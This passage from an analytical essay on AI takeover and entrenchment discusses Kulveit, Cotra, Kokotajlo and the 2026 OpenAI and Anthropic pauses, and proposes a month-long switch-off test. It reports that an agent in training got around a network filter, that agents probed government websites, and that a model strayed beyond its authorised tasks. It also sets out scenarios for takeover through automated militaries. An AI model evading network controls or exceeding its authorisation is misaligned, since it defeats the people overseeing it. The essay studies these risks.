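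Kulveit replied in the comments that owning something gives you power only as long as the state enforces your property rights. He also doubts that an institution's leaders control it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit expects governments and companies to have AI that serves the institution rather than its leader, so a president could become a figurehead too. Davidson asked why presidents would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

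Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others. Similarly, AIs might take over some countries violently, and others would then surrender without a fight. The East India Company's history supports this objection, because the Nizam signed his treaty after decades of Company victories. There is much better historical evidence for entrenchment after a show of force than without one.

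Davidson then tried to make the best case for the theory and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty AI companies, several competing groups of countries, and AIs that don't seek power but give their owners very little of what they produce. People who refuse to use these AIs fall behind, and those who use them adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree to stop, and many would deny that anything was wrong. He still thought a change this large was unlikely. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many people would have to cooperate, since a dozen leaders might manage it when hundreds who distrust one another might not.

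Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for leaving out organised resistance. He argues that in their accounts each change makes the next one worse, and nothing counters this. He expects people to mobilise for and against AI, and societies to take different paths. By "social singularity" he means an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, so it could happen before such AI arrives. The criticism is fair, since people react to what they fear as well as to what has happened. But conflict could also speed up entrenchment, because a government that feared its neighbour would have more reason to automate its army.

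The 2026 essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions the theory's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for voters and customers to correct institutions' mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, people have less protection to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but they may also be less able to notice and stop the loss.

### A test of entrenchment

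These arguments would be easier to settle if we could tell how entrenched AI already is. One test is whether an institution could switch off its AI systems within a month, and what it would lose by doing so. AI is entrenched there if nobody has the authority and the means to do this in that time, or if the institution's leaders or the public would not accept the loss.

The share of work that AI does is a poor substitute for this test. Two tax offices might each use AI for 90 per cent of their assessments. The first has kept its inspectors to check the results, and they could take over again, though with long delays. Only the second is entrenched, because it dismissed its inspectors five years ago and could not replace them in a month.

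Entrenchment alone isn't a takeover. The danger comes from systems that people can't switch off without serious harm and that might also act against them. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that crop yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers gave up all their machines. Farming has depended heavily on machines for decades, but tractors don't threaten anyone, because they have no aims and cannot farm without people.

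In 2026 the highest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Its June report, *When AI builds itself*, says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code the company accepted in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

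Anthropic would probably still pass the test. Less than two years ago its engineers wrote nearly all its code themselves, and they could presumably do so again, though more slowly. Losing Claude might also slow Anthropic less than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If those gains disappeared, activity would fall by as much as 64 per cent, but releases by about 23 per cent. However, Anthropic may differ from the developers they studied, and a month without Claude would let its competitors get ahead.

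Most other firms are much less dependent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that 22 per cent of American firms used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier, according to a Census Bureau survey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. But the share of firms that reported any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent. A firm that sees no such effect could probably stop using AI fairly cheaply. Both surveys are self-reported, and neither would show whether a few essential firms, such as banks or electricity companies, had become unable to stop.

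OpenAI comes closer to failing the test in one important task, searching its own agents' records. No team of people could read them all in a month, so switching off the models that do the searching would stop most of the investigation.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies did switch some systems off. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

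In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering all remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

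OpenAI's August pauses are over. The wider pause was still in force as of the latest reports, from the end of September, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

The pauses are evidence against the idea that competition already makes stopping impossible, and an example of the resistance that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out. But they were a fairly easy test. A developer that delays a model no customer has used loses time and perhaps its lead. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and ministries use every day would also harm patients and citizens, who might demand it back. The pauses show that a developer can stop its own work, but they aren't evidence that anyone else could make it stop, because the companies could end them whenever they chose.

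### The point of no return

People could lose their chance to prevent a takeover long before they fail to switch an AI off. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He had already applied much the same test to the conquistadors' victims.

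He gives three examples in which that date comes before any AI rules the world:

- An AI company has a superhuman system safely contained but can't align it, and competitors who don't believe the warnings are about to build and release their own.
- Fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
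- AI is still unimpressive at most things but very good at persuasion, and public debate becomes so divided that no government will take the danger seriously.

The second example is the closest to entrenchment. It can happen without a misaligned AI at the time, as long as enough people have a financial reason to keep going.

One reader objected that a point of no return exists only in relation to some way of intervening. A falling ball soon moves too fast for a weak net to stop, but a stronger net could still catch it later. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had defined the point relative to a particular group and its influence. For AI there may be many such points. Campaigners might lose their influence in one year, regulators several years later, and a government willing to cut off the electricity later still. The entrenchment test specifies an institution and a period, so people can repeat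 it every year to see whether the cost is rising.

### When every army is automated

Cotra describes a much later stage by asking what would happen to a sector if all its human workers disappeared. AI reaches *adequacy* when the sector could still make some progress without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows them down.

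She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She also expects the resulting systems to master robotics, mining and chip-making. By the time AI reaches supremacy in producing its own chips, power and machines, she writes, every country will rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. The forecast depends on AI mastering physical work fairly soon after research, which Lee doubts. It also depends on every government fully automating its military, although some might accept weaker forces to keep human soldiers.

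If Cotra is right, an AI would have no armed force left to seize, because governments would already have handed over their armies for protection, as the Nizam did with his. The AI would not need a coup or a claimant whom officers could imagine obeying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI might decline so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone. It calls for a precise definition of this loss and for long-term studies that could detect it early.

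An automated army would also be unusually hard to switch off. Suppose two rival countries each have one, and either could safely do without it if the other did too. Neither could switch its army off alone, because its rival might attack before enough human soldiers had been trained to replace it. The armies would be entrenched unless both countries agreed to switch them off together. Inspectors would then have to check that each country had kept its promise, but by that time they might depend on the same AI systems they were supposed to be checking.
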